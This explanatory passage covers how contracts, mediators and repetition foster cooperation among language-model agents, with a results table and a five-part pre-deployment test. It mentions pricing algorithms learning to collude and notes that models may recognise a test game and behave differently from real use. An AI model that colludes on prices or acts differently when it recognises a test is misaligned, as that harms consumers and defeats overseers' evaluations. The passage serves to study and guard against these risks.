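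The running example shows why contracts and mediators can work without any learning. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 3 and defecting earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Cooperating is then the better move in a single round, whatever the other player does. A mediator can be almost as effective if it cooperates for both players when both delegate and defects on behalf of a lone delegator. An agent that delegates then gets 3 if the other delegates too, and never does worse than it would by defecting.

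The scores below run from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation of 1,000 steps in which the more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | All six agents equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
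| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation did best, but not for every model. With a mediator, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85, while Qwen scored 0.58 and GPT-4o only 0.24, largely because they often failed to delegate. Repetition gave more even results, between 0.50 and 0.65 for all six models. Cooperation was much lower when partners kept changing, even though the agents could see each other's records. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet.

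With δ at 0.8, these games lasted five rounds on average, and agents saw only the last three, so the experiment could not have detected slow learning. The simulation changed only how common each model was, so the rise to 0.99 under repetition does not mean that any model learned to cooperate. All six agents use models from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers warn that the same mechanisms could support collusion. For example, two sellers could sign a contract that penalizes price cuts. Payments can also counter collusion. *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design* (Norman, 2023) describes a system of taxes on pricing algorithms that makes the competitive outcome the profitable one. In Norman's simulations, simple learners colluded in a pricing game structured as a prisoner's dilemma, and the taxes restored competition. Compass Lexecon, an economic consultancy, partly funded the research.

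### A test before deployment

The evidence supports a test with five parts, run on the agents in the form in which they will be deployed:

1. Choose the criterion in advance. An operator might require that both agents cooperate in at least 95% of 1,000 consecutive rounds, and should report the share of pairs that never manage it along with the time taken by those that do. For pricing agents, lasting cooperation would count as a failure.
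2. Keep running after the results level off. The slow Bush-Mosteller pairs looked stable for two million rounds, and Shi and colleagues' lattice looked cooperative at round 100, just before cooperation collapsed. The run should last at least as many rounds as a pair will spend together in use. If that is impossible, the result is "no cooperation within *N* rounds", not "no cooperation".
3. Vary the starting point and the partner. Some pairs should start from mutual defection and others from mutual cooperation. Partners should include copies of the same agent, different agents, older versions and a player that always defects. The fall from 85% to 20% after re-pairing shows how misleading a test with familiar partners can be.
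4. Force one defection and time the recovery. Frick first lets the agents play for 50 periods without learning so that their behaviour settles, and also checks what happens when the defection lasts for five periods. It is worth repeating this with learning switched on, because in deployment one accident can change what a learner does next.
5. Repeat the test after every model update, including with pairs in which only one agent has the new version.

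Ruling out a lower failure rate requires testing more pairs. If all 100 pairs in a test reach cooperation, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, since a system that fails that often has a 5% chance of passing all 100 trials.

Regulators could use much the same procedure. Antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, but algorithms can learn to collude by trial and error without making one. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulation of the firm's market, which they can't do with a human manager.

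An operator cannot learn from such a test which partners its agents will meet in the field, how often those partners will change, or whether their owners will redesign them to exploit a cooperative opponent. Language models may also recognise a standard game and play it differently from a real negotiation with the same payoffs. Simulated timetables can also be far off. Assuming one price an hour, the Q-learning simulations implied that the petrol stations would take about a century to reach stable collusion, but their margins rose within a year or two.
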